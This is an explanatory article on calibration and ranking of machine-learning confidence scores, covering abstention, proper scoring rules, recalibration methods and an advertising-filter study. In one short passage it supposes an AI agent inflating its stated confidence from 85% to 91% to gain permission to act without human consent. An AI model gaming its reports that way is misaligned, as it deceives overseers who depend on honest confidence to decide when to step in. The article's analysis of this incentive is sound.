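# Calibration and selection: what happens to confidence estimates that also steer decisions

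## Calibration, ranking and what a decision needs from a confidence score

A confidence score is a number that a machine-learning model gives with an answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be correct. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph "cat" with a confidence of 0.93. Language models can give more than one such score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer from the confidence it states when asked, such as "I am 80% sure", and points out that one can be accurate while the other is very inaccurate.

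People can read these scores as probabilities, like a 70% chance of rain, or use them to make decisions. Four kinds of decision are common. A system may abstain unless the score passes a threshold, which is called selective prediction. It may choose, as when a language model writes 32 solutions to a problem and returns the one with the highest score. It may defer, handing the case to a doctor, a moderator or a larger model when the score is low. Or it may advise, showing a person both the answer and the score so that they can decide whether to accept the answer.

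Developers would like one score to both give an accurate probability and lead to good decisions, but it is not clear that one score can. Training a score to produce good decisions might make it less accurate as a probability, and correcting the probability might make the decisions worse. To make the question manageable, we need to separate two properties of a score, calibration and ranking.

### Two properties of a score

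A confidence score is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, it matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, 80% of the answers given a confidence of 80% are correct. A score is overconfident if it is higher than the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so nobody can check it on a single answer, which is either right or wrong.

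The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over the bins. A perfect score is zero. The score depends, sometimes strongly, on where the evaluator draws the bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got drastically different pictures of how reliable the forecasts were.

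Ranking is how well a score places correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever its numerical values. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A tie counts as half, so a score that never varies gets an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. A perfect ranking gets 1.

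Two invented models show how well a model can do on calibration while doing badly on ranking, and vice versa. Both answer the same ten questions and get the same seven right. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence. Model B gives all seven correct answers 99% and all three wrong ones 95%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the seven correct answers | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence on the three wrong answers | 70% | 95% |
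| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answers above an 80% threshold | none | all ten |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstention. Its score holds no information about which answers are wrong, so no threshold can separate good answers from bad ones, and the system answers everything or nothing. Model B ranks its answers perfectly, but an 80% threshold still lets all three errors through. (Its ECE is 0.29 if the two confidence levels fall into separate bins and 0.28 if a single bin runs from 90% to 100%.) Raising the threshold to 97% would catch every error.

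A threshold also fixes the system's coverage, the share of cases that it answers itself. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually lets in more errors. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers against coverage. Model B's curve stays at zero up to 70% coverage. Beyond that, every added answer is wrong, so the error rate rises to one in eight at 80% coverage, two in nine at 90%, and three in ten at 100%. No score could do better for a model that gets seven questions in ten right, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures real classifiers against an ideal curve of this shape. Model A's scores all tie, so its curve is flat, with an expected error rate of three in ten at any coverage.

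Real language models fall somewhere in between. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) found that published AUROC values for factual question answering cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. The loss became negligible only at 0.95 and above, far higher than any method they found in the literature achieves on questions that test knowledge.

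Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration deserves more attention. Yona and colleagues want evaluators to prioritize ranking, which they call discrimination, over calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the confidence scores that language models write out are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the scores' actual values. They also reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. Which property matters more depends on the decision, and a short calculation shows how for abstention.

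### When a system should answer

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the answer is correct with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is the cheaper course when 1 − p is less than c, that is, when

p > 1 − c.

This is Chow's 1970 rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) starts its theory of abstention from it. With c = 0.2, the system should answer whenever the probability of being correct exceeds 80%.

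On the ten questions, Model A then abstains every time, for a total loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2. This is the lowest loss its score allows, since answering everything would give a loss of 3. Model B, with its scores taken at face value, answers everything and has a loss of 3. Model A therefore does better with a calibrated but uninformative score than Model B does with an informative one. Moving the threshold to 97% would reverse this, because Model B would abstain on only the three wrong answers and its loss would fall to 0.6.

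Chow's rule compares p with a single threshold, so the score has to be accurate near that threshold but elsewhere only has to fall on the correct side of it. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) worked out how much loss miscalibration causes in decisions of this type. It causes none when the stated confidence and the actual frequency lie on the same side of the threshold. When they lie on opposite sides, the loss per case is the distance from the actual frequency to the threshold, times a constant for the stakes, which is 1 under Chow's loss function. With the 80% threshold, answers that carry 85% confidence and are right 99% of the time cause no loss, though the score is 14 points too low. Answers that carry 85% confidence and are right 75% of the time each cause an extra loss of 0.05.

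The same researchers tested this on hate-speech detection, with six pre-trained models, fourteen datasets and eleven thresholds between 1% and 99%. For each combination, they estimated how much miscalibration harmed decisions and compared that with the benefit of recalibration, which means using labelled data to adjust a finished model's scores to match observed frequencies. The estimate tracked the benefit closely (r² = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit), but ECE hardly tracked it. A developer can infer little from a large ECE about whether a particular decision will suffer. Nor does a small ECE rule out harm, since *Beyond ECE* (2026) shows that a few very confident errors can leave ECE low while the risk has no upper limit.

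Some systems limit how often the model can abstain instead of assigning a penalty to each abstention. For example, a clinic's specialists may have time to review only 40% of scans, so the model must handle the other 60% with as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that the best policy, like Chow's, accepts the cases whose risk lies below a cutoff. Here the limit determines the cutoff, so the system accepts the 60% of cases with the highest scores, whether those scores run from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.98 to 0.99. Any score that ranks the cases correctly by risk will do. Model B would suit the clinic despite its overconfidence, because it ranks its answers well. Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores also leaves the accepted cases unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot use this point to argue against the common belief that calibrating an image classifier helps it abstain.

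A cap on errors, such as at most 5% wrong among accepted answers, falls between the two. The order of the scores is still enough to define the best policy, but finding the cutoff takes labelled examples, because the scores alone do not show where the error rate reaches 5%.

### Rewarding a truthful probability

An evaluator who wants one measure of both calibration and the information in a score can use a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster, or penalizes them if the sign is reversed, based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if stating one's true belief maximizes the expected reward, and strictly proper if every other statement has a lower expected reward.

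The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, so the forecaster does best by stating p = q. This result depends on squaring the distance between p and the outcome. If the penalty were the distance itself, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%.

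Some rules are proper without being strictly proper, meaning that an honest forecast gets the best expected score but other forecasts can match it. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the example of counting misclassifications, which depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls. Someone who believes 70% can therefore state 99% and expect the same score. A reward for getting one threshold decision right generally has the same problem. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids it when training language models to supply probabilities for automated decisions. Its reward covers every threshold and puts extra weight on the high ones, where a system typically decides whether to act. Because every threshold has some weight, the true probability remains the only best report.

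The Brier score also splits into three parts. Group the answers by stated confidence p. Let f be the share of correct answers within a group and m the share of correct answers overall. Then

Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − m)² + m(1 − m).

The average of (p − f)² is the calibration part, which measures how far the stated confidence is from the frequency. The average of (f − m)² is resolution, which measures how much the groups differ in accuracy and counts in the forecaster's favour. The remaining term, m(1 − m), is outcome uncertainty, which is the same for every confidence score on the same set of answers. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that every strictly proper score splits in this way, including scores for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

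For both invented models, outcome uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Model A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.21. Model B has a resolution of 0.21, the maximum possible here, and a calibration error of 0.271, almost all of it from the three confident mistakes, so its Brier score is 0.271. Model A therefore gets the better score under a strictly proper scoring rule, although only Model B's confidence separates right from wrong. Bröcker warns more generally that, among unreliable forecasts, the better informed one is not guaranteed to get the better score. Anyone using a Brier score to guide decisions therefore needs its components as well as the total.

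### Correct on average, wrong case by case

A confidence score can be calibrated and still lead to poor decisions. Suppose 100 answers all carry 80% confidence. Fifty are easy and always correct, and fifty are hard and correct 60% of the time. Eighty are correct overall, so the score is calibrated. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining a penalty of 0.25, Chow's rule is to answer when confidence is above 75%, so the system answers all 100. Each hard answer then incurs an average penalty of 0.40, which is 0.15 more than abstaining, or 7.5 more over all fifty. Adjusting the 80% figure cannot recover this loss, because the easy and hard answers share the same score.

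Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the spread of true probabilities among cases with the same score the grouping loss, and they show that it matters most when the calibrated score is close to the threshold. In their hate-speech experiments, elaborate recalibration methods did no better than a simple one. Methods that used the model's internal representation of each text, such as retraining the model's last layer, produced larger gains, but one of them took about ten million times as much computing time as the simple recalibration.

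A score that gave the correct probability for every case would be calibrated, would rank the answers as well as possible, and would satisfy Chow's rule at any threshold. There would be no trade-off among these goals. Real scores fall short of this, so the kind of error they make matters.

### Three meanings of "conflict"

Someone who claims that calibration conflicts with good decisions may only mean that the two goals favour different scores. An evaluator choosing between Model A and Model B as they stand would pick Model A based on ECE but Model B based on AUROC. A training method can also improve one measure while worsening the other.

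The claim may instead be about selection. A score is calibrated for a particular set of answers, and using the score to select answers changes that set. Zhuang and colleagues observed this with a verifier, a model that scores how likely an answer is to be correct. When answers were considered individually, those scored at 80–90% were correct 92% of the time. When the same verifier was used to select the best of 32 candidates, the selected answers in that score range were correct 78% of the time.

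Or the claim may be about incentives. Suppose an AI agent may act without a human's consent only when it reports at least 90% confidence, and its training rewards completed tasks. The agent can then get more reward by reporting 91% than by truthfully reporting 85%, even if the rule that scores its reports was strictly proper before permission to act depended on them.

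## Image classifiers that decline to answer

An image classifier usually gets its confidence score from the same numbers that determine its answer. The network computes a number called a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability is the confidence score.

Neural networks are often overconfident, and researchers have developed many methods to correct this. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether better calibrated scores also make abstention work better.

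### A dispute over calibration methods

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested five training methods known to improve calibration. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and another network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over 1.2 million images. They measured how well each network's confidence separated its correct answers from its mistakes.

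Three of the methods illustrate how such training works. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Label smoothing lowers the target for the labelled class from 100% to about 90%, so that training pushes the network less strongly towards certainty.

On CIFAR-10, a network called ResNet-110 gave these results, averaged over three runs for the last two columns:

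| Training | ECE | AUROC | Error rate among accepted images, averaged over all coverage levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 0.908 | 0.99% |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 0.869 | 1.51% |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 0.907 | 1.07% |

Mixup improved calibration but worsened the ranking. Focal loss improved calibration more and hardly changed the ranking. Label smoothing worsened the ranking most, with an AUROC of 0.819 and an average error rate of 2.45%. The harm was similar for the ImageNet network.

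Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at which answers lost confidence. Overconfidence is an average over all answers, and most of a good classifier's answers are correct, so training can close the gap between average confidence and accuracy by lowering confidence in the correct ones. They found that mixup and label smoothing did this. Overall ECE improved, but the correct answers became underconfident. Under label smoothing, their scores also overlapped more with those of the mistakes, which makes the two harder to separate with a threshold.

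On CIFAR-100, however, mixup slightly lowered the average error rate of a wide ResNet, from 5.20% to 5.05%, even though the network's ranking of its answers moved slightly further from the ideal. This is probably because mixup made the classifier more accurate, leaving fewer mistakes to catch. Both changes are about as large as the variation between runs, so they may be due to chance. In general, though, a system that ranks its answers less well can still make fewer errors after abstaining if it starts with fewer errors.

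The same researchers also tested temperature scaling, which recalibrates a trained network by dividing all its logits by one number, the temperature. Fitting the temperature on held-out images, as is usual, made error detection slightly worse. Even choosing the best temperature using the test images themselves, which a developer could not do in practice, improved it only negligibly.

Rabanser and Papernot contrast this with Galil and colleagues (2023), who compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling can improve abstention. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the harm that Zhu and colleagues observed came from methods that train a different network, while Galil and colleagues recalibrated existing ones. Both groups report small effects from temperature scaling itself, but they disagree about the direction.

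### The selective-classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot study what limits abstention by measuring the selective-classification gap, their term for how far a system's accuracy falls short of the ideal at each level of coverage. For example, a classifier that labels 80% of images correctly could reach 0.80 / 0.90 = 88.9% accuracy at 90% coverage if it rejected only mistakes. If it reaches 84%, the gap is 4.9 percentage points.

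They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

gap ≤ Bayes noise + approximation error + ranking error + statistical noise + remaining slack

Bayes noise comes from inherently ambiguous images, such as a blurred photograph that could show either a wolf or a dog. Even the best possible classifier would get some of these wrong. Approximation error measures how far the actual network falls short of that best classifier on the images the network accepts. Statistical noise comes from testing on a limited number of images, n, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The remaining slack covers imperfect training and differences between the training images and those the system receives in use.

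Ranking error is the accuracy lost by choosing the wrong images to answer. Suppose the classifier's true chances of being correct on four images are 95%, 90%, 60% and 50%, and the system may answer two. Answering the first two gives the best expected accuracy, 92.5%. If the confidence score instead ranks the first and third images highest, the expected accuracy is 77.5%, so the ranking error is 15 percentage points.

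Because the formula gives an upper limit, its terms do not show how much of the gap each cause accounts for. The terms also interact, since a larger network often has both a lower approximation error and a better ranking. The formula still helps identify what a calibration method could improve. A method applied to a finished classifier can help only by changing which images the system accepts, because it cannot remove ambiguity from the images or change the labels the classifier gives them.

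### What recalibration does to the order

Some recalibration methods cannot reverse how two images rank by confidence. Isotonic regression, for example, uses labelled data to fit a function that converts old scores into new ones and never assigns a lower new score to a higher old one. It might turn 95% into 88% and 80% into 71%. A system with fixed coverage then accepts the same images as before, so its calibration error can fall to almost nothing without the system catching any more mistakes.

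Recalibration can make selection less accurate when it gives different images the same score. Histogram binning divides the scores into ranges and replaces every score in a range with the share of correct answers found there. Suppose 100 images have scores between 80% and 90%, and the classifier labels 83 of them correctly. All 100 now get a score of 83%. If the system can answer only 50 of them, it has to choose at random and can expect 83% accuracy. Choosing the 50 with the highest original scores might have given 88%. Isotonic regression can also create ties, because its fitted function usually has flat stretches.

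Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for abstention. They cite experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which both binning and vector scaling, a method that adjusts the logits of each class separately, consistently lowered AUROC. The problem with binning can be fixed simply by using the original score to decide which images to accept and the binned score to report how likely each answer is to be correct.

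Temperature scaling adjusts a classifier's confidence through a single parameter, the temperature T. A temperature above 1 moves the class probabilities closer together and so reduces confidence, while a temperature below 1 increases it. The top class stays the same, so accuracy at full coverage does not change. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how a developer can fit T by trying a range of values on held-out images and keeping the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

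The order of the images can change, however. Let d be the distance between the logit of the top class and the logit of a rival class. The confidence in the top class is then

confidence = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(−d / T) over all rivals).

With two classes there is only one rival, so the image with the larger d has the higher confidence at every temperature, and no two images can swap places. With three or more classes, the confidence depends on how the rivals are spread out. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes and two images:

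| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | −2, −3, −3 | 0, −0.1, −3 |
| Distances of the two rivals | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 3 |
| Confidence at T = 1 | 57.6% | 51.2% |
| Confidence at T = 3 | 41.1% | 42.8% |

Image 1 has two rival classes that both score moderately below the top class. Image 2 has one rival that scores almost as high as the top class and another that scores far lower. At T = 1, the rivals of image 1 contribute 0.37 each, for a sum of 0.74, and those of image 2 contribute 0.90 and 0.05, for a sum of 0.95. Image 1 has the smaller sum and therefore the higher confidence. Raising the temperature to 3 nearly doubles the sum for image 1, to 1.43. The sum for image 2 grows less, to 1.34, because its close rival was already contributing almost the maximum of 1. A system that could answer for only one of the two images would accept image 1 before temperature scaling and image 2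 afterwards.

Whether this swap helps depends on which label is more likely to be correct. The developer chose the temperature to make the probabilities accurate on average, which doesn't favour helpful swaps over harmful ones. This would explain why experiments find small effects in opposite directions.

Two images swap ranks if their confidences cross anywhere between T = 1 and the fitted temperature. In the example, any fitted temperature above about 1.72 is enough. Rabanser and Papernot also argue that swaps are very rare because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but that doesn't follow, since the fitted temperature only has to be past the crossing, not exactly at it. How much temperature scaling reorders real images has to be measured experimentally.

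### Four scores compared on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot ran such an experiment with three networks of increasing size: a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. For each, they compared plain softmax confidence with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and an ensemble. Self-adaptive training partly replaces the labels of uncertain images with the network's own predictions as training goes on. The ensemble averages the probabilities of five networks trained separately from different starting points.

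Rabanser and Papernot report these figures for the small network, where the gap is an average over all levels of coverage:

| Confidence score | ECE | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.019 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed about 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. The ensemble had more than twice the calibration error of the temperature-scaled network but a much smaller gap. A developer who chose between them by ECE would pick the temperature-scaled network, which is worse at abstaining.

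The ensemble does better because it has information that the single network lacks. One network may give two images the same 80% confidence, while the other four agree about the first image and disagree about the second. Averaging the five networks' predictions then gives the two images different confidences. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which describes the same comparison, also attributes the ensemble's advantage to this change in how images are ranked. The ensemble requires training and running five networks. Averaging can also change the labels, so the smaller gap may not come from better ranking alone.

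The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. With plain softmax, the average gap was 0.086 for the small network, 0.033 for the ResNet-18 and 0.031 for the WideResNet-50. Ensembles reduced the last two gaps to 0.026 each. Ambiguity in the data can also widen the gap greatly. In a smaller experiment with the language model Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest, a difference that better confidence scores cannot fully remove.

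These comparisons hold coverage equal, so they leave out one benefit of temperature scaling, which is that a fixed threshold more closely matches the minimum chance that an accepted image is labelled correctly. The small network's original scores were off by 14 points on average, so an 80% threshold could let through many images whose chance of being labelled correctly was much lower than 80%.

Training can also improve calibration and ranking together. Zhu and colleagues looked for flat minima, which are parameter settings where small changes have little effect on a network's training loss. They reasoned that a small change should then be less likely to turn a correct answer into a mistake, and that this should go with a wider gap between the confidence of correct and incorrect answers. They combined two techniques for finding flat minima and improved both error detection and calibration.

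### Predicting the classifier's own mistakes

Ordinary calibration only requires the score to be right on average, so a calibrated score of 80% can cover a mixture of easy and hard images. Multicalibration is stricter because the score must match the frequency of correct answers within many overlapping groups of cases, such as dark images, images of animals, or images that produce a certain pattern inside the network. If the easy and hard images each form such a group, the 80% score doesn't meet this requirement. Correcting it gives the two groups different scores, which also improves the ranking of images by confidence.

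Listing in advance all the groups that might matter is difficult. An alternative is to train a second model to predict when the classifier will be wrong. If its predictions are more accurate than the classifier's own confidence, it has found a group of cases in which that confidence is off. Gollakota and colleagues (2025), whose theorem Rabanser and Papernot adapt, proved that the size of this improvement sets a minimum for the classifier's multicalibration error. If the second model's squared prediction error is 0.01 lower than that of the classifier's confidence, for example, the multicalibration error on the corresponding groups must be at least 0.005. Conversely, a large multicalibration error means that some predictor of this kind can beat the classifier's confidence.

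Rabanser and Papernot use the theorem to derive a limit on ranking error, but their proof omits a factor of 1/c, where c is the coverage (the share of cases the system answers). The proof therefore doesn't establish the limit they state, and the missing factor is largest for systems that answer few cases.

They also tested the idea in practice by training ResNet-18 classifiers on 80% of the training images and using the other 20% to train a small network to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal representation of each image. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage grew considerably during training when the classifier used plain softmax or temperature scaling, but stayed close to its starting level with self-adaptive training and with ensembles. On a harder set of car photographs, the advantage grew with every method except the ensemble. The researchers plotted only the change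 in the advantage since the first round of training, so there could have been an advantage from the start even where the line is flat. The pattern still fits the other experiment, since temperature scaling left unused information about mistakes that could have improved the score.

A developer can also use this test to fix the confidence score, by replacing it with the second model's prediction. The second model must be trained on enough labelled mistakes, and a very accurate classifier may make few or none on its own training images. Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason such methods can fail. One way to avoid the problem is to hold back some of the labelled images, as Rabanser and Papernot did.

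### Rejecting images for the sake of calibration

The methods described so far aim to reject likely mistakes. Selective recalibration, published in 2024, instead chooses which cases to reject so that the calibration error on the remaining ones is low. This lowered accuracy among the accepted images on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of human cells, but raised it on CIFAR-100-C, which contains CIFAR-100 images with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

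Rejecting images can lower a classifier's calibration error while also lowering its accuracy. In an invented example, a system has to reject half of 200 images. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 90% and gets them all right, and gives the other 100 a confidence of 60% and gets 60 right. The first group has a calibration error of 10 points because the system is underconfident, and the second has none. To minimize calibration error, the system should reject the first group, which leaves it with an accuracy of 60%, but rejecting the second group would have left it with 100%.

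Now suppose the system gets only 50 of the first 100 images right. Its 90% confidence is far too high, and rejecting that group is best for both calibration and accuracy. In general, the two goals are compatible when the badly calibrated cases are overconfident mistakes, and they conflict when those cases are underconfident correct answers.

Corrupted images may often be of the first kind. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap grew as the corruption became more severe, because the classifiers made more mistakes with high confidence. They also saw a large gap on tissue images from a different hospital system. This could explain why selective recalibration helped on CIFAR-100-C, but it does not explain the result on RxRx1, which may have a different cause.

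### Calibration error among patients who are ill

A 2026 study of clinical prediction for 25 conditions found that selective performance was worse where calibration error on the positive class (the patients who have the condition) was higher. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that calibration matters little for abstention, because calibration error on one class can reflect something different from overall calibration error.

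Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A model gives 20 of those 50 a 90% probability of being ill and gives everyone else 2%. It therefore labels 980 patients healthy with 98% confidence and is right about 950 of them, or 96.9%. Overall the model looks well calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.012, even though it misses 30 of the 50 ill patients.

Abstention makes this model worse, raising the error rate on accepted cases from 3.0% to 3.1%. The model is least confident in its 20 correct diagnoses of illness, so it withholds those first. All 30 sick patients it missed stay among the accepted cases.

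A measure computed only on the 50 ill patients would reveal the problem, because the model gives them an average probability of illness of only 37%. But recalibration could not solve it, because the 30 missed patients have exactly the same score as the 950 healthy ones, and any adjustment to that score would change it for all 980. A solution would require more information about the patients, such as another test result, or a better way of using the information the model already has.

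Measured in this way, error on the positive class is partly a measure of ranking. It could well correlate with poor abstention across 25 conditions even if temperature scaling improved abstention in none of them. To check whether a calibration method has helped, a developer can compare error rates among accepted cases at the same coverage before and after applying it, and separately count the ill patients the system accepted as healthy.

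## An advertising filter that breaks a calibrated score

An image classifier that can abstain uses its own score to decide which cases to answer. In larger systems, other components often select the cases, using information the score does not contain. In search advertising, for example, one model scores how relevant each ad is to a query, filters remove some ads, and an auction decides which of the rest to show.

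In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied such a system at Microsoft Ads. The score is meant to be the probability that an ad is relevant to the query. Relevance is judged against a written standard, whether or not anyone sees the ad, so the researchers could check calibration at every stage, including for ads that the system later removed. They could not have done this with clicks, because users can click only on ads they see.

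Before filtering, the scores' ECE was 1.56 percentage points in one region and 1.85 in another. Filtering changed only the set of ads, not the model, but it raised the ECE to 7.84 and 8.09. Among the ads with the highest scores, the share that was relevant was 6 to 24 points lower than the scores implied.

### How selection changes the error

Take a group of ads with similar scores. Let R be an ad's error, meaning the outcome (1 if relevant, 0 if not) minus the score. Let A be 1 if the ad survives the filter and 0 if it doesn't, and let π be the share that survives. Multiplying R by A keeps the survivors' errors and sets all the others to zero, so

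average of R × A = π × (mean error of survivors).

The covariance of R and A, which measures whether ads with higher errors survive more often, is by definition

Cov(R, A) = average of R × A − π × (mean error of the whole group).

Substituting the first line into the second and dividing by π gives

mean error of survivors = mean error of the whole group + Cov(R, A) / π.

Suppose 1,000 ads each score 80% and 800 of them are relevant, so the mean error is zero. The filter keeps 500 ads, of which 350 are relevant. The survivors' errors add up to 350 − 0.8 × 500 = −50, so the covariance between survival and error is −50 / 1,000 = −0.05. Dividing by the survival rate of 0.5 gives the survivors' mean error, −0.10. Only 70% of the survivors are relevant, so the score is 10 points too high for them.

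A filter could make the score too high if it favoured high bids and some advertisers bid highly on loosely related searches. Somani and colleagues do not identify which signals were responsible at Microsoft. A filter that favours relevant ads makes the score too low. In the researchers' example, 1,000 candidates each have a score of 10%, and 100 are relevant. A filter keeps 200 candidates, including 40 of the relevant ones, so 20% of those kept are relevant and the score is 10 percentage points too low.

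Stricter filters make the score less accurate. If the correlation between error and survival is −0.1 among ads scored at 80%, the score is 4 points too high when half the ads survive and 12 points too high when one in ten does.

### When calibration survives

A calibrated score stays calibrated among the ads a filter keeps exactly when the covariance is zero at every score. A filter that uses only the score meets this condition because it treats relevant and irrelevant ads with the same score alike. Among ads scored at 80%, for example, 80% of those it keeps are relevant. For the same reason, a calibrated classifier that abstains below a threshold remains calibrated on the cases it accepts.

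The filter can also use the information that went into the score, such as the query and the ad text, as long as the score is already the best probability that anyone could derive from that information. In general, the score stays calibrated for the ads that pass unless passing the filter reveals something about an ad's relevance that the score doesn't already reflect. Choosing the highest score can break calibration when the competing scores contain further information about the outcome, as they may when they belong to several answers to one question. *Calibration Matters* (2022) addresses a related problem in advertising, where the highest of several noisy click predictions tends to be an overestimate.

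### Three sources of error

Somani and colleagues split the survivors' mean error into three parts. Inherited error is the mean error before filtering. Composition shift comes from a change in the share of ads in each score group. For example, low scores might be accurate and high scores 10 points too high. If the filter then removes all the low-scoring ads, the mean error rises even though the error among high-scoring ads hasn't changed. Residual shift is the change in mean error within the groups, which the covariance formula describes.

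In percentage points, with negative numbers meaning that the scores are too high, the researchers measured:

| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Composition shift | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Residual shift | −7.5 | −7.0 |
| Mean error after filtering | −7.3 | −7.8 |

The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. Almost all the error was residual shift. Recalibrating the model's original scores could not have removed this shift, because it arises even when those scores are perfectly calibrated.

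These parts add up to the mean error, not to ECE. Positive and negative errors can cancel in the mean error, but here it was nearly as large as the ECE, so little cancelled and the scores were too high almost throughout.

### Recalibrating on the survivors

The researchers' fix was to recalibrate the scores just before the auction, using only ads that had passed the filter. They fitted an isotonic regression to about 500,000 labelled ads from an earlier week. They then ran a 20-day test that randomized 5% of search requests in the two regions between the original and the recalibrated scores.

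| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE before the auction | 7.84 → 3.14 | 8.09 → 2.34 |
| ECE among ads shown | 6.33 → 2.33 | 7.11 → 1.43 |
| Ad coverage | −3.1% | −9.2% |
| Click-through rate | +1.0% | +2.0% |
| Users quickly returning from an ad | −1.2% | −2.4% |
| Revenue (changes not significant) | +0.2% | −0.1% |

Ad coverage, normally the share of searches that show ads, fell mainly because recalibration lowered inflated scores, so the filter blocked irrelevant ads it had previously let through. If the minimum relevance score is 70%, for example, an ad scored at 75% passes, but it fails after recalibration lowers its score to 65%.

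Calibration improved decisions here because the system uses the scores' numerical values. Isotonic regression preserves the order of the ads, except that it can create ties, so a system that always kept the same number of top-scoring ads would have gained almost nothing. For the same reason, raising the filter's minimum on the original scores would have removed the same ads. The auction combines relevance with other quantities, so no single threshold change would reproduce calibration's effect there. The test had no group with a higher minimum, so it does not separate the benefit of accurate scores from the benefit of showing fewer weak ads.

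### A replay on public data

Somani and colleagues also simulated filtering on two public datasets: KuaiRand, with 6.7 million records from a video app, and Criteo, with 16.5 million from online advertising. They calibrated a model that predicted clicks. A second model predicted long views on KuaiRand and purchases or similar actions on Criteo. The filter kept 10% of the items, favouring those the second model scored either high or low.

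When the filter used only the click score, the score stayed calibrated. When both models had the same information, small calibration errors appeared because a trained model only approximates the best possible probability. The researchers then withheld some information, such as the user's history, from the click model. On Criteo, this raised ECE after filtering from less than 1 point to 6.85 points when the filter favoured high scores and 7.68 when it favoured low ones. Recalibrating on the examples that passed the filter reduced these errors to 0.70 and 0.53 points.

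On KuaiRand, withholding information made little difference, and ECE stayed at or below 1.21 points. Extra information does serious damage only if it strongly predicts the outcome. The Criteo result also suggests a different repair, giving the scoring model the information the filter uses. This could also improve the ranking.

### Recalibration changes what survives

Recalibrated scores can lead a system to select different cases, for which the new scores may be wrong. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) shows that repeated recalibration may never settle. Suppose a model predicts the same click rate for two ads, although users click on the first 70% of the time and on the second 10%. The advertisers bid 4 and 2 per click, and the system shows every ad whose bid times its predicted click rate is at least 1.

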